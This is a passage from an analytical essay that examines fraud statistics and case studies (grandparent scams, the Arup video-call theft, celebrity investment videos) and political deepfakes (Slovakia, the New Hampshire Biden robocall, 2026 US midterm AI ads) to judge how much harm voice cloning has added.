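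| A government body | 197,496 | 228,202 | 265,975 | +35% |
| A romantic partner | 69,582 | 65,717 | 59,490 | −15% |
| Technical support | 89,593 | 91,234 | 69,221 | −23% |

This is the opposite of what a surge in scams using cloned voices of grandsons would produce. But the table counts reports whether or not the person lost money, and in 2024 only 22 percent of impostor reports mentioned a loss. These figures therefore come closer to measuring the number of attempts in the expected-harm formula than the success rate, so scammers could be making fewer calls and succeeding more often.

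The data book doesn't list losses to scammers posing as relatives, but they can't account for much of the total lost to impostors. People reported losing $3.5 billion to all impostors in 2025, including nearly $1 billion to fake businesses and about $920 million to fake government bodies (FTC, 2026). Romance scammers apparently took another $1.48 billion. (The FTC notice with that figure has "million", but it also gives a loss of $2,020 per person, which would mean only about 730 victims nationwide.) That leaves roughly $100 million for fake relatives, fake friends and fake technical support together. The remainder is approximate because one report can fall into several categories.

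The gap between older and younger adults in reported losses to a fake relative or friend has narrowed, although cloning should have widened it if grandparents are the main targets. The FTC (2019) found older adults more than three times as likely as younger ones to report such a loss. The FTC found them 73 percent more likely on 2022 data, and its *Protecting Older Consumers 2023–2024* (2024) gives 53 percent on 2023 data. For 2024, the FTC (2025) no longer listed this fraud among the four to which older adults were especially prone. The category covers every means of contact, though, so a rise in text-message scams against younger people could narrow the gap even if calls to grandparents had become more effective.

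Among older adults' 2024 reports of losing money to scams that began with a phone call, 40 percent concerned a fake business, 23 percent a fake government body and 15 percent a prize or lottery. The remaining 22 percent is another rough upper limit on the share involving fake relatives, because it also includes every other kind of phone scam.

The FBI counts distress scams separately, but its totals are small. The FBI's *2023 Elder Fraud Report* lists just over 200 complaints from people over 60, with losses of about $2.3 million, or roughly $11,500 per complaint. 6abc's *Seniors lost $4.8 billion to scammers in 2024* puts losses at $2.7 million in 2024, and the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts them at over $5 million in 2025.

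The apparent doubling in one year may be real, but the 2023 figure covers only people over 60. The 2025 figure appears in a chapter on AI, beside a description of cloned voices, and the FBI does not say whether every case involved one. If the 2025 figure counts only suspected clones, distress scams as a whole rose by more than the figures show, but if it counts all distress scams, the part due to cloning is unknown.

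The FBI receives reports of only a small share of grandparent scams. Investigators in one of the Dominican call-centre cases identified more than 400 victims who had lost over $5 million, about as much as the FBI recorded for the entire United States in 2025. In 2023, the FTC received well over a hundred times as many reports of scammers posing as relatives or friends as the FBI received complaints about grandparent scams from people over 60. One active gang, or one police force that encouraged victims to file complaints, could change the FBI's recorded losses by two or three million dollars.

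### The frauds that grew fastest

Business email compromise is a better test. In this fraud, a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to get a firm to send money. The sums are much larger, and the employee who makes the payment may well know her manager's voice. The FBI's two reports allow a five-year comparison for complainants over 60, some of whom filed for a business.

| Type of fraud | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2022 to 2025 |
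|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | $356m | $477m | $382m | $385m | $568m | +19% |
| Confidence and romance, including distress scams | $432m | $420m | $357m | $389m | $584m | +39% |
| Technical support | $238m | $588m | $590m | $982m | $1,041m | +77% |
| Government impersonation | $69m | $137m | $180m | $208m | $413m | +203% |
| Investment | $239m | $990m | $1,243m | $1,834m | $3,519m | +255% |

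Business email compromise grew most slowly, and its losses fell in 2023, the first year of good cloning. The two frauds just above it in growth, confidence and romance fraud and fake technical support, provide less evidence about familiar voices. Distress scams made up under 1 percent of confidence and romance losses in 2023. Romance victims usually have no earlier memory of the scammer's voice, and victims of fake technical support are talking to strangers.

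Copying the voices of people the victims knew was therefore probably not the main cause of the general rise in fraud. Cloning could still have had an effect, because firms may have tightened their payment checks since 2022, and their losses might have fallen further without cloning.

Investment fraud grew fastest, and some of it uses cloned celebrity voices. But losses among people over 60 had already quadrupled between 2021 and 2022, before voice cloning tools were good. Total losses reported to the FBI also grew fastest in percentage terms in those early years, rising by about 64 percent in 2021 and 49 percent in 2022, then by 21, 33 and 26 percent in the next three years. In dollars, however, the increases in 2024 and 2025 were the largest of the five, at over $4 billion each, so the totals don't settle much about whether AI is to blame.

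Very large losses also rose sharply early on. The number of older adults who told the FTC they had lost $100,000 or more nearly tripled from 1,329 in 2020 to 3,835 in 2022, then rose 19 percent to 4,556 in 2023.

People often cite the growth of impostor scams as evidence of what AI has done. Reported losses have nearly tripled since 2020, to $3.5 billion. But some of the costliest scams start with a fake security alert, often in a bank's name. The scammer persuades the victim to move money to "protect" it, and may take everything in the account. People over 60 who each lost more than $100,000 to scammers posing as businesses or government bodies lost a total of $55 million in 2020 and $445 million in 2024, according to InvestmentNews' *Seniors face surge in high-dollar impersonation scams, FTC warns* (2025).

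A scammer posing as a bank employee doesn't need to copy a particular person's voice. Speech software might still help a scammer who has the wrong accent or wants to make thousands of automated calls, but a generic synthetic voice would be enough. Restricting the cloning of real people's voices would therefore not prevent these uses.

Scam texts about unpaid road tolls inflate the number of impersonation reports. They helped raise reports of government impersonation by 40 percent in 2025, while losses rose by only about 17 percent. In 2024, the FBI received over 59,000 complaints about toll scams, with total losses of almost $130,000, or about two dollars per complaint. Part of the 2025 increase in reports may also come from better collection of reports. By that summer, the FTC had about 40 new sources of toll-scam reports covering 30 states, according to its *Consumer Sentinel Network News*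 (2025).

Scam losses in Australia fell while voice cloning spread. Australians lost 2.03 billion Australian dollars in 2024, 26 percent less than in 2023 and close to the 2021 level, according to official figures quoted by BioCatch, a company that sells fraud detection. Reported fraud losses in the United States rose by about a quarter over the same year, although criminals in both countries could download the same models. BioCatch credits the Australian government's lead in preventing scams, which is plausible, though the company has a commercial interest in fraud prevention. The fall supports the premise that existing defences can offset extra risk, at least when a country works to prevent scams, but losses might have fallen further without cloning.

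### The FBI's first count of AI

The FBI began counting complaints that involve AI in 2025. It recorded 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million out of a total of $20.9 billion.

| Type of fraud | AI-related complaints | Share of that type's complaints | AI-related losses | Share of that type's losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All crime | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893.3m | 4.3% |
| Investment | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0m | 7.3% |
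| Employment | 691 | 2.8% | $12.6m | 3.5% |
| Confidence and romance, including distress scams | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0m | 2.0% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3m | 1.0% |
| Technical support | 574 | 1.2% | $19.5m | 0.9% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | 0.8% | $7.1m | 0.9% |

Investment fraud accounts for 71 percent of the AI-related losses. The distress scams account for just over $5 million, about 0.6 percent of AI-related losses and 0.02 percent of all losses reported to the FBI. The crime types the FBI lists add up to only about 13,500 of the 22,364 AI-related complaints and $799 million of the losses, so the breakdown is incomplete.

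The table doesn't establish that cloning is a minor problem, because AI here means any use of AI, including fake profiles, forged pictures and chatbots that write emails. The FBI says investment scammers use it to hold thousands of different conversations at once, which requires no voice. Even if every AI-related case were correctly identified, we still wouldn't know how much of the $893 million involved cloned voices.

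The cases are also not correctly identified. Analysts apply the AI label only when the person complaining mentions AI, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. A victim who doesn't suspect that the voice was cloned won't mention AI, and better clones are less likely to raise suspicion. About 16 percent of the FTC's 2024 reports for victims aged 80 and over were filed by someone else, such as a son or daughter, who presumably never heard the call.

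It is just as easy to attribute a fraud to AI when the criminals used none. A grandmother who sent money to a sobbing stranger may decide afterwards that the voice was cloned because that is less embarrassing than having been fooled by a person, especially if the news is full of such stories. Listeners in Barrington and colleagues' experiment judged a third of genuine voices to be fake, even though they had nothing to be embarrassed about. An investor who put money into a fake "AI trading" program might also mention AI in his complaint, which could then be labelled as AI-related even if the criminals didn't use AI to deceive him.

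The FBI thinks the count is too low. It compares the $632 million in AI-related investment losses with the total of more than $8 billion, and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. The conclusion may be right, but the comparison doesn't support it, because the same gap would appear if most investment scammers didn't use AI.

There is no earlier count of AI-related fraud to subtract from this one. Some victims would have fallen for an ordinary email or a human caller anyway, so subtracting the $893 million from the total would not give the losses in a world without AI. Nobody knows what share would have, but if it were four-fifths, for example, and they had lost the same amounts, AI would have added about $179 million.

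The average losses are more suggestive. AI-related business email compromise cost about $224,000 per complaint, against $122,000 for the rest. AI-related investment fraud cost about $145,000, against $117,000. This fits the idea that a convincing fake persuades people to hand over more money. But AI-related romance and confidence scams cost less than the rest, about $30,000 against $40,000. A firm that loses a large sum will also probably investigate, which makes it more likely to discover and report the use of AI. And with only 135 AI-related business complaints, two or three huge thefts could account for the whole difference in that category.

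The FTC cites research in which only 4.8 percent of mass-market fraud victims had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. If that share rose to 6 percent, reports would increase by a quarter even if the amount of fraud stayed the same. The FTC estimates that older adults lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion to fraud in 2024, compared with the $2.4 billion they reported. That range is so wide that voice cloning could have added several billion dollars in losses without anyone being able to detect it from the estimate.

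If the $5 million in reported losses from distress scams were 4.8 percent of the total, the total would be about $104 million. This is a crude estimate. The true figure could be higher, because the FBI receives only some of the complaints people make, or lower, because people who lose a lot are probably more likely to complain. These scams are a serious crime against frightened old people, but the losses are still small compared with those from investment fraud.

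Reported financial losses leave out some of the harm from cloned voices. The FBI describes job applicants who disguise or fake their voices in online interviews. Their lips don't quite match the sound, and a cough can be heard without the matching movement on screen. Victims reported losing almost $13 million to AI-related employment fraud, but the FBI thinks the fake applicants usually aim to get into a company's computer network. Whatever they do once inside would be recorded elsewhere, if at all.

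### Celebrity investment videos

Voice cloning contributes most directly to fake video in this kind of fraud. Once lip-sync software was free, scammers needed only a cheap way to imitate Elon Musk's voice to make a video of him recommending an unknown trading platform.

The New York Times reported in August 2024 that Steve Beauchamp, an 82-year-old American retiree, lost more than $690,000 after watching such a video in late 2023. Its makers had taken a real interview with Musk, replaced his voice with a clone and altered his mouth to match the new words. Beauchamp first sent $248, then the rest over several weeks as the scammers kept persuading him to send more.

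The video attracted the victim, but the scammers took most of the $690,000 through ordinary salesmanship. Attributing the whole loss to the clone would therefore be wrong, but so would attributing only $248 to it, since he might never have contacted the scammers without the clone.

Investment club scams work in a similar way. Scammers advertise a group on social media, often with a fake endorsement, and steer its members into fraudulent investments. The FBI says the clubs use AI-generated videos and voices of celebrities, chief executives and other trusted figures, sometimes in video calls. It received about 1,600 complaints about investment clubs in 2025, with losses of $160 million, or about $100,000 per complaint. It doesn't say how many of the victims had seen a fake video.

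Fraudsters were faking endorsements before they used fake video. In 2018 Martin Lewis, a British journalist who gives financial advice on television, sued Facebook over fraudulent advertisements that used his name and photograph. In July 2023 a video circulated in which Lewis seemed to recommend an investment. Nobody has published a test of how many more people pay after seeing such a video than after seeing a photograph with an invented quotation. In experiments on political fakes, a headline deceived about as many people as a recording, so the video may not add much. But viewers of those fakes already had opinions about the politician, and nobody was asking them for money.

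A mimic could also have dubbed Musk or Lewis, and the fee would be trivial for an advertisement that thousands of people will see. Cheap cloning makes a bigger difference when a scammer wants many versions. The scammer can make 20 celebrities appear to speak the same script in several languages, see which version brings in the most victims, and make another when a platform removes it. With mimics, the scammer would have to find and pay a new one each time, and ask each to take part in an obvious fraud.

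Scammers still have to buy or otherwise reach an audience for these videos, so platforms can restrict them in ways they can't restrict phone calls. Reports of AI deepfake scam advertisements on Google fell by 90 percent after the company changed its policies on celebrity impersonation, according to PPC Land's summary of Google's safety report. Google was measuring its own success, however, and the scammers may have gone elsewhere. PPC Land also cites a Reuters report that Meta's internal projections put scam advertising at up to 10 percent of its 2024 revenue, which gives Meta less reason to act quickly.

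If voice cloning has had a large undetected effect, it is most likely in investment fraud. That is the biggest and fastest-growing category, and AI appears in more of its complaints than in those of any other fraud in the FBI's table. If cloned celebrity voices were responsible for even 2 percent of the $8.6 billion lost in 2025, that would be $173 million, more than 30 times the reported losses to distress scams. The 2 percent is a made-up figure, but victims linked 7.3 percent of the losses to AI of some kind.

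### The Arup video call

The British engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million in early 2024 to impostors on a video call. A finance employee in its Hong Kong office received a message that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in Britain and mentioned a secret transaction. The employee suspected a scam at first, but stopped doubting after a video conference with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. The employee then made 15 transfers totaling 200 million Hong Kong dollars, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

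Hong Kong police believed that the criminals had downloaded existing footage of the staff and used AI to add fake voices. The fake colleagues hardly interacted with the employee. They asked for a self-introduction, gave instructions and ended the meeting abruptly. So the criminals may have needed only a few prepared clips with convincing soundtracks, rather than software that could hold a conversation.

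This fraud is close to the case where voice cloning should matter most, because a written message alone had already failed. The gang could have afforded mimics with $25 million at stake, but it would have needed one for each of several little-known executives. It is unclear how well the employee knew the real voices.

The Arup theft also shows how much a single case can change the official counts. It was nearly as large as the $30 million that all American victims of AI-related business email compromise reported for 2025. If it had happened in the United States a year later, it would have almost doubled that figure.

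### The fake Guido Crosetto

In February 2025 criminals telephoned some of Italy's richest business people, impersonating Guido Crosetto, the defence minister. The first callers claimed to work for the ministry. Then a voice like Crosetto's, apparently an AI clone, asked for money to free Italian journalists kidnapped in the Middle East. The targets reportedly included the fashion designer Giorgio Armani and Patrizio Bertelli of Prada. Massimo Moratti, a former owner of Inter Milan football club, sent nearly one million euros and said afterwards that it had all seemed real. Crosetto made the fraud public within days, and police traced Moratti's money to an account in the Netherlands and froze it.

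The scammers who used a voice clone told almost the same story as the gang that had impersonated Le Drian a decade earlier with a mimic and a silicone mask. On the known figures, they took far less than the earlier gang, which got about 55 million euros.

These cases don't show that the clone was the weaker tool, because they differed in other ways. The Le Drian gang worked for many months, while the Italian calls came to light almost at once. Banks and police recovered all the money in one case and only part of it in the other, which had little to do with the voices. The Italian criminals were also imitating an Italian minister to prominent Italians, who had heard him on television and in some cases knew him, whereas the Le Drian gang's two best-documented victims were not French.

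The resemblance between the two frauds is good evidence for premise 1, that prominent people could already be impersonated. It gives less support to premise 2, that a lower price leads to few extra attempts. The Italian scheme needed no mask or mock office, only telephones, a list of rich people's numbers and a sample of Crosetto's voice, which any of his interviews would provide. A gang that fails when impersonating one minister can try the same story with another minister's voice the following week.

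## Political fakes before and after good voice cloning

People who fear that voice cloning can swing an election usually cite one of two cases, both audio recordings. One appeared two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023. The other reached New Hampshire voters by phone in January 2024.

### The Slovak recording

In the Slovak recording, Michal Šimečka, who led the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the election with Monika Tódová, a journalist at the newspaper Denník N. The supposed plan included buying votes from the Roma minority, according to Savoia in *Slovakia’s election deep fakes show how AI could be a danger*. No such conversation took place, and both said so immediately. But the denials were harder to spread because Slovakia has a silence period before each vote, when the media may not discuss election news.

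IPI, a press-freedom organisation, describes the clip as a still image of the two speakers with subtitles and poor sound that did not seem authentic. Anyone who doubted the voices or couldn't make them out could still read the accusation in the subtitles, so the fake relied partly on text.

Estimates of its audience differ widely. In *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, Kőváry Sólymos (2023) traced it through social networks and chain emails and wrote that tens of thousands of people heard it. Savoia gives a figure in the millions, but it covers two fakes on Facebook, TikTok and Telegram. The far-right Republika party posted the other fake, in which Šimečka seemed to announce a plan to raise the price of beer.

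Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine, won the election. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) opens by stating outright that the fake changed the result. The main evidence for that claim is that Šimečka had led in the polls, including the exit polls. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, reply that Fico's distrustful supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters, so the polls probably understated his support.

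Another reason the exit polls are poor evidence is that the people surveyed had just voted and had already had two days to hear the recording. Any votes it changed should show up in both the exit polls and the result, so it can't easily explain the gap between them.

Fico's party beat Šimečka's by about 148,000 votes, so the recording would have had to switch about 74,000 votes from Šimečka's party to Fico's to account for the lead. That would have been impossible if only 50,000 people heard it, and would have taken one in 27 listeners if two million did.

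De Nadal and Jančárik also describe conditions that long predated the recording. Pro-Kremlin websites had been active since at least 2010, only 18 percent of Slovaks trusted their government, and over half the population believed false stories about election manipulation. These conditions help explain Fico's popularity, but they don't rule out a late effect from the recording. People who already suspect fraud may be unusually ready to believe a recording of it being planned.

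*The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues instead that the recording played a key role in getting disenchanted voters to the polls. But it calls its analysis speculative and hypothetical, because the necessary data were not available in early 2024. The recording probably did not decide the election, though nobody can say how many votes it moved.

### The New Hampshire robocall

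The New Hampshire case is much better documented, because investigators obtained the emails of Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind it. Kramer sent a script to an acquaintance at 8:57 a.m. on 20 January 2024, three days before the state's Democratic presidential primary. By 10:13 he had two versions of the message in a voice like Joe Biden's, made with ElevenLabs. These details come from the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), in which the US communications regulator set out its case for fining him.

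According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, the acquaintance was a New Orleans street magician who said the audio took him 20 minutes and cost $1. Kramer's father paid the magician $150 on Kramer's behalf.

The message told Democrats to save their vote for November and said that voting on Tuesday would only help the Republicans elect Donald Trump. Kramer included the word "malarkey", a favourite of Biden's, to get people's attention. He also made the calls display the phone number of a former state party chair who was helping to run a campaign for Biden. Kramer had asked for around 25,000 calls, and the calling company had started 9,581 by 7:12 on Sunday evening. That figure doesn't show how many people picked up or listened to the end.

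The penalties were out of all proportion to the cost of the recording:

- The FCC fined Kramer 6 million dollars. It counted 1,000 dollars for each of 3,000 calls with a false number and then doubled the total for egregiousness, according to CyberScoop.
- Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay 1 million dollars, half of what the FCC had first sought, WBUR (2024) reported.
- New Hampshire brought 26 criminal charges, according to the Washington Examiner's *Biden robocall scam mastermind fined $6 million for New Hampshire plot*. A jury acquitted Kramer in June 2025.

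Cloning saved Kramer little money, since a mimic would have cost a few hundred dollars at most. It mainly saved him time, because he would otherwise have had to spend a Saturday morning looking for a Biden impersonator willing to tell Democrats to stay at home. The rest of the scheme, including the voter list, the automatic dialling and the false number, used older technology.

In their review of election deepfakes for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that the call had much impact, because it worked only on people who believed the president was personally phoning them. That condition is too strict, because American campaigns often send out recorded messages from politicians, and a listener only had to believe that Biden had recorded one. Biden still won the primary easily as a write-in candidate, but his victory doesn't show how many of the people called stayed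 at home.

PolitiFact noted that the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. Other consultants may have thought it had failed, or the fines may have frightened them. Only the second explanation would mean that existing defences worked, so the two have very different implications for premise 4.

### How many fakes there were in 2024

Two famous cases reveal little about how common political fakes are. Half of the 78 cases that Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed involved no intent to deceive. In 22 cases, candidates or their supporters used AI for campaigning, apparently to improve their material in 19 of them. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone to speak to voters. The other 39 cases were deceptive, and all could have been imitated cheaply without AI. Four of these were financial scams, which leaves 35 deceptive political fakes in a year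 of elections around the world.

The counts below compare AI fakes with cheapfakes and all come from Kapoor and Narayanan's review. The last column assumes that no AI fake replaced a cheapfake that someone would otherwise have made.

| Who counted, or where | Cheapfakes for each AI fake | Most that AI could have added to the number of fakes |
|---|---|---|
| News Literacy Project, 2024 US election | 7 | 14% |
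| An Indian fact-checker | About 10 | About 10% |
| Bangladesh | Over 20 | Under 5% |

Cheapfakes in 2024 included a slowed-down speech by Kamala Harris, similar to the Pelosi video, and a video in which actors falsely accused Harris of a hit-and-run. Someone also cut the word "not" from a speech by the Indian politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. One video in the database of AI cases actually showed a hired actor, so even professional fake trackers can mistake a cheapfake for a deepfake.

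These ratios support the sceptics, but they compare numbers of items, not viewers or harm. They also cover AI of every kind, so cloned voices can only have made up part of the increase. The counts depend, too, on what fact-checkers caught. Fact-checkers can often debunk relabelled or edited footage by finding the original, but a cloned recording has no original to find, so the counts may miss more deepfakes than cheapfakes.

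The databases are also small. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* reports that its own collection and three others each held fewer than 100 examples a few months after the US presidential election. Researchers at Purdue University, who included posts by ordinary users and went back to 2017, found just under 500. Brookings considers even that far from representative of the AI political content online. A graph of such cases over time would reflect both how many fakes there were and how hard people were looking for them.

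### The 2026 midterms

Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy organisation, warned in December 2025 that people who thought the danger had passed needed to "wake up", according to Route Fifty's *AI’s elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025). She was right as far as the amount of AI in politics is concerned. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American political advertising, found a steep rise during the campaign for the November 2026 midterm elections. Its *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) gives the September figures, and its *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) gives the October total. Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) gives a figure from just after the vote.

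| Date | AI ads identified | Spending on them | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole 2024 cycle | – | $50,000 | Shuham |
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million | Wesleyan Media Project |
| September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million | Wesleyan Media Project |
| October 2026 | – | $137 million | Wesleyan Media Project |
| November 2026 | – | $187 million | Deck |

The 2024 figure comes from *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026). Spending rose more than 3,000-fold, mostly because it started near zero. The project finds AI ads through news reports, disclaimers and its own coders and warns that it misses some.

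The spending also doesn't measure deception. The project counts any ad that AI generated or enhanced, including those with a cartoonish AI background, and doesn't report how many contain a candidate's cloned voice. In September, 69 percent of the ads had no disclaimer about AI. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a similar figure of more than 70 percent for AI campaign videos.

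One of the ads does show a change in the kind of fake. The Republican Party's Senate campaign committee made a video of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, reading out social media posts he had written years earlier. At one point he seems to comment, "So true. So true." Talarico never filmed the video. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that the words "AI-generated" appeared in small type in a corner.

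Before voice cloning, the committee could have shown the posts on screen while a narrator read them in a sinister voice, as attack ads have done for decades. The fake used the same real posts but added the impression that Talarico was saying these things now, and with enthusiasm. Asking whether the words are accurate, or whether viewers know that AI made the video, doesn't capture that effect.

The sponsors of such ads have also changed. In 2024 most of the misuse did not come from campaigns, according to the Social Science Research Council. By 2026 a national party committee was using invented footage of an opponent in its ads. Legal limits were incomplete. Texas, for example, bans political deepfakes only in the 30 days before an election, and the outside group Citizens for Sanity posted six AI ads mocking Talarico months before the vote, according to PolitiFact.

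This growth seems to contradict premise 2, that cheaper tools lead to few extra attempts, but price can't be the main explanation. Sponsors had spent an average of about $490,000 promoting each of the 164 ads identified by September. A sponsor with that budget could always have hired an impersonator and a video editor. Better video, faster production and a change in what campaigns consider acceptable are more likely causes, and voice cloning is only one part of the technology.

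Attitudes changed unevenly between the parties. About 90 percent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups, according to Deck. Democrats mostly avoided AI and campaigned against it. Shuham reported that one Talarico ad carried the line "Made by humans, not AI". *Generative Propaganda* had argued that damage to reputation restrains the use of deepfakes, but in 2026 it apparently restrained Democrats much more than Republicans.

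In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing that she was withdrawing. Video generators had by then begun to produce speech along with the picture. A forger without these tools could have faked the headline, but would have struggled to produce the whole bulletin. Connolly won with 63 percent of the vote, so the fake could have reduced her share by several points without changing the outcome.

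### Whether demand limits misinformation

If Simon, Altay and Mercier are right, fakes made with basic editing have not transformed politics because limited attention, rather than a shortage of fakes, has always constrained their influence. Extra fakes compete for the same small audience, which is already inclined to believe them.

Kapoor and Narayanan add that old footage with a false caption, and even clips from video games, can spread widely among people who want to believe them. They also recall that OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 in 2019 partly for fear of misinformation, and that many expected a flood of it in 2023 after Meta released LLaMA, a far stronger model, but neither warning came true. They note, however, that their argument may apply best to close, polarised races in which the main parties are equally able to reach voters.

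Some evidence from 2026 fits this view. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* suggests, while admitting this is speculation, that a mayoral campaign's AI videos were aimed less at local voters than at online influencers who already liked the candidate. Such videos can bring in donations and followers without winning many votes.

The most common objection concerns timing. Over a whole campaign, other news can crowd out a lie, and journalists have time to correct it. In the last two days they may not have time, and in Slovakia the silence period made correction harder. An effect that fades within a week, as in one experiment on politicians' reputations, could still matter if the vote comes before it fades. A false caption can also appear two days before a vote, but cloning lets people fake new statements by a candidate at short notice, as Kramer did in a little over an hour.

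De Nadal and Jančárik object that researchers measure misinformation mainly on public platforms, while propagandists increasingly use WhatsApp and Telegram, where nobody can count the audience. The Slovak recording seems to have circulated widely on Telegram channels that supported Fico. De Nadal and Jančárik also doubt that findings from countries with trusted mainstream media apply to Slovakia, where trust in the news is extremely low and people are more likely to seek out alternative sources. They add that even a small group of believers can have a large influence on politics.

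They also stress the role of politicians. Fico kept quiet about the recording, but other prominent politicians shared it. Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister, posted it to a Telegram channel with more than 10,000 followers on the eve of the vote, according to The Dial. Someone who makes a fake doesn't need to buy an audience if a politician with a following shares it. This weakens the claim that distribution remains expensive, although the same is true for cheapfakes.

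Languages with few fact-checkers present a similar problem, because fewer fakes get corrected or counted. The low share of deepfakes in Bangladesh may therefore partly reflect what local fact-checkers could detect. The best free cloning tools also tend to cover major languages first, which may have protected smaller ones for a time. The objection is plausible, but the existing counts can't confirm it.

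In a town council race, voice cloning would mainly help to fool people who know the candidate, such as colleagues, party officials and the one local reporter who might check. Few voters know what she sounds like, so a friend of her opponent could read the script almost as convincingly as a clone. Two facts still suggest that cloning adds more in a local race than in a presidential one. No professional mimic imitates her, and she may get almost no press coverage, so a fake could go uncorrected.

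The New Hampshire call shows a gap in the demand argument, because demand limits what spreads on social media much more than it limits a message sent straight to voters. Nobody who received the call had gone looking for misinformation, and it was aimed at people who trusted Biden, not at people who disliked him. It used his voice to gain their trust, much as an impostor scam uses a grandson's. A phone call also reaches a chosen person directly, without competing for attention in a news feed.

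### What the Russian and Iranian campaigns achieved

Foreign propagandists have time, staff and access to the same tools, so they are a useful test of whether reaching an audience is still the main difficulty. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind one Russian and one Iranian campaign that used ChatGPT.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 stories under their names in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, according to Ahmed's *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (2026). Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the writing seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish it. The operators' AI-written social media comments apparently attracted little attention, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian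 influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, staffed by locals who apparently didn't know who they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread widely enough that officials denied them.

Both campaigns support the view that finding an audience is harder than producing content. The Russians went to the trouble of setting up an organisation, and the Iranians had more success through real outlets than by posting comments themselves. But the Iranian case counts against Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that AI doesn't make distribution cheaper, because the Iranians used convincing articles and invented reporters to get editors to give them an audience for free.

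Neither campaign is known to have depended on a cloned voice. The Russian claims that drew denials relied on forged documents, one of the oldest tools of propaganda. The two cases are therefore better evidence about AI writing than about voice cloning. Publication in a dozen outlets also doesn't show how many readers believed the stories or changed their minds.

### When nobody has measured the effect

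After the midterms, CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) reported that AI ads did not seem to have swayed the elections, and that experts thought the real harm might lie in deeper divisions and lost trust. That is a reasonable first impression, but an effect may have gone undetected because nobody could look properly. Stronger evidence would come from a study that compared similar people with and without exposure to the ads and found no difference large enough for it to detect.

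Most of the reassuring evidence about political deepfakes is of the first kind. The large advertising experiment cited in *Don't Panic Yet* is closer to the second. It had a comparison group and was large enough to detect small changes, and it found minimal effect. But it tested ordinary ads, so it is reassuring about cloned voices only if people react to them in much the same way.

Election results can't show whether the fakes changed votes. Almost all the AI ads in 2026 favoured Republicans, and they ran alongside ordinary ads, news coverage and opponents' complaints about AI. If a Republican lost after running them, the ads might have backfired, or they might have saved a few votes in a race the candidate would have lost anyway. Researchers can no longer measure the effect of the Slovak clip because nobody recorded who heard it before voting.

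The New Hampshire call would have been easier to study. The state keeps records of who votes, and Kramer supplied a list of names and numbers. If the company called only some of the people on the list, researchers could compare their turnout with that of similar people it didn't call. With 5,000 people in each group and turnout of around half, they could reliably detect a drop of just under 3 percentage points, or about 140 voters, but they might miss a smaller one.

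Even a good study of that kind would measure the effect of the whole call. To isolate the effect of cloning, researchers would need to compare the call with one in which a human impersonating Biden reads the same script. For the Talarico ad, the right comparison is a version in which a narrator reads the same posts. Reliably detecting a difference of one percentage point in viewers' support for Talarico would take nearly 40,000 viewers of each version. A campaign that spends half a million dollars promoting an ad could run that test, but it would have little reason to publish the result.

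## What a voice or a recording still proves

According to premise 4, existing defences and the habit of doubting what we see and hear prevent most of the extra harm from cheap cloning. But doubt can also cause harm, because people who learn to distrust fake recordings may distrust real ones too. For example, a woman who secretly records her manager harassing her may find that nobody believes the recording. The formula for expected harm leaves out such cases because it includes only successful deceptions.

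### The liar's dividend

Doubt about recordings helps guilty people when they can pass off real ones as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend. People tried this before voice cloning was good. In 2017 Jim Fouts, an American mayor, dismissed recordings of himself insulting women and Black people as "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed them (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, *The Liar's Dividend*, 2024).

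Politicians can now dismiss an inconvenient video by saying that AI made it. In September 2025, when a reporter asked Donald Trump about a video of someone throwing a bag out of a White House window, he said AI had probably generated it, although his own staff had already told journalists that it showed maintenance work. The same week, Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, suggested that AI had produced a video of an American strike on a boat, which the US government had published itself. Neither video depended on anyone's voice, and neither man named a particular tool. They relied on the public's general idea of what AI can do, and adding or removing one cloning tool would hardly change that idea.

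The idea that video can be faked can do damage even while the technology is poor. In late 2018, some months after Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, had a stroke, opponents claimed that a video of him was a deepfake. The video was probably genuine, but the accusation contributed to a failed coup, as the philosopher Regina Rini notes in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020).

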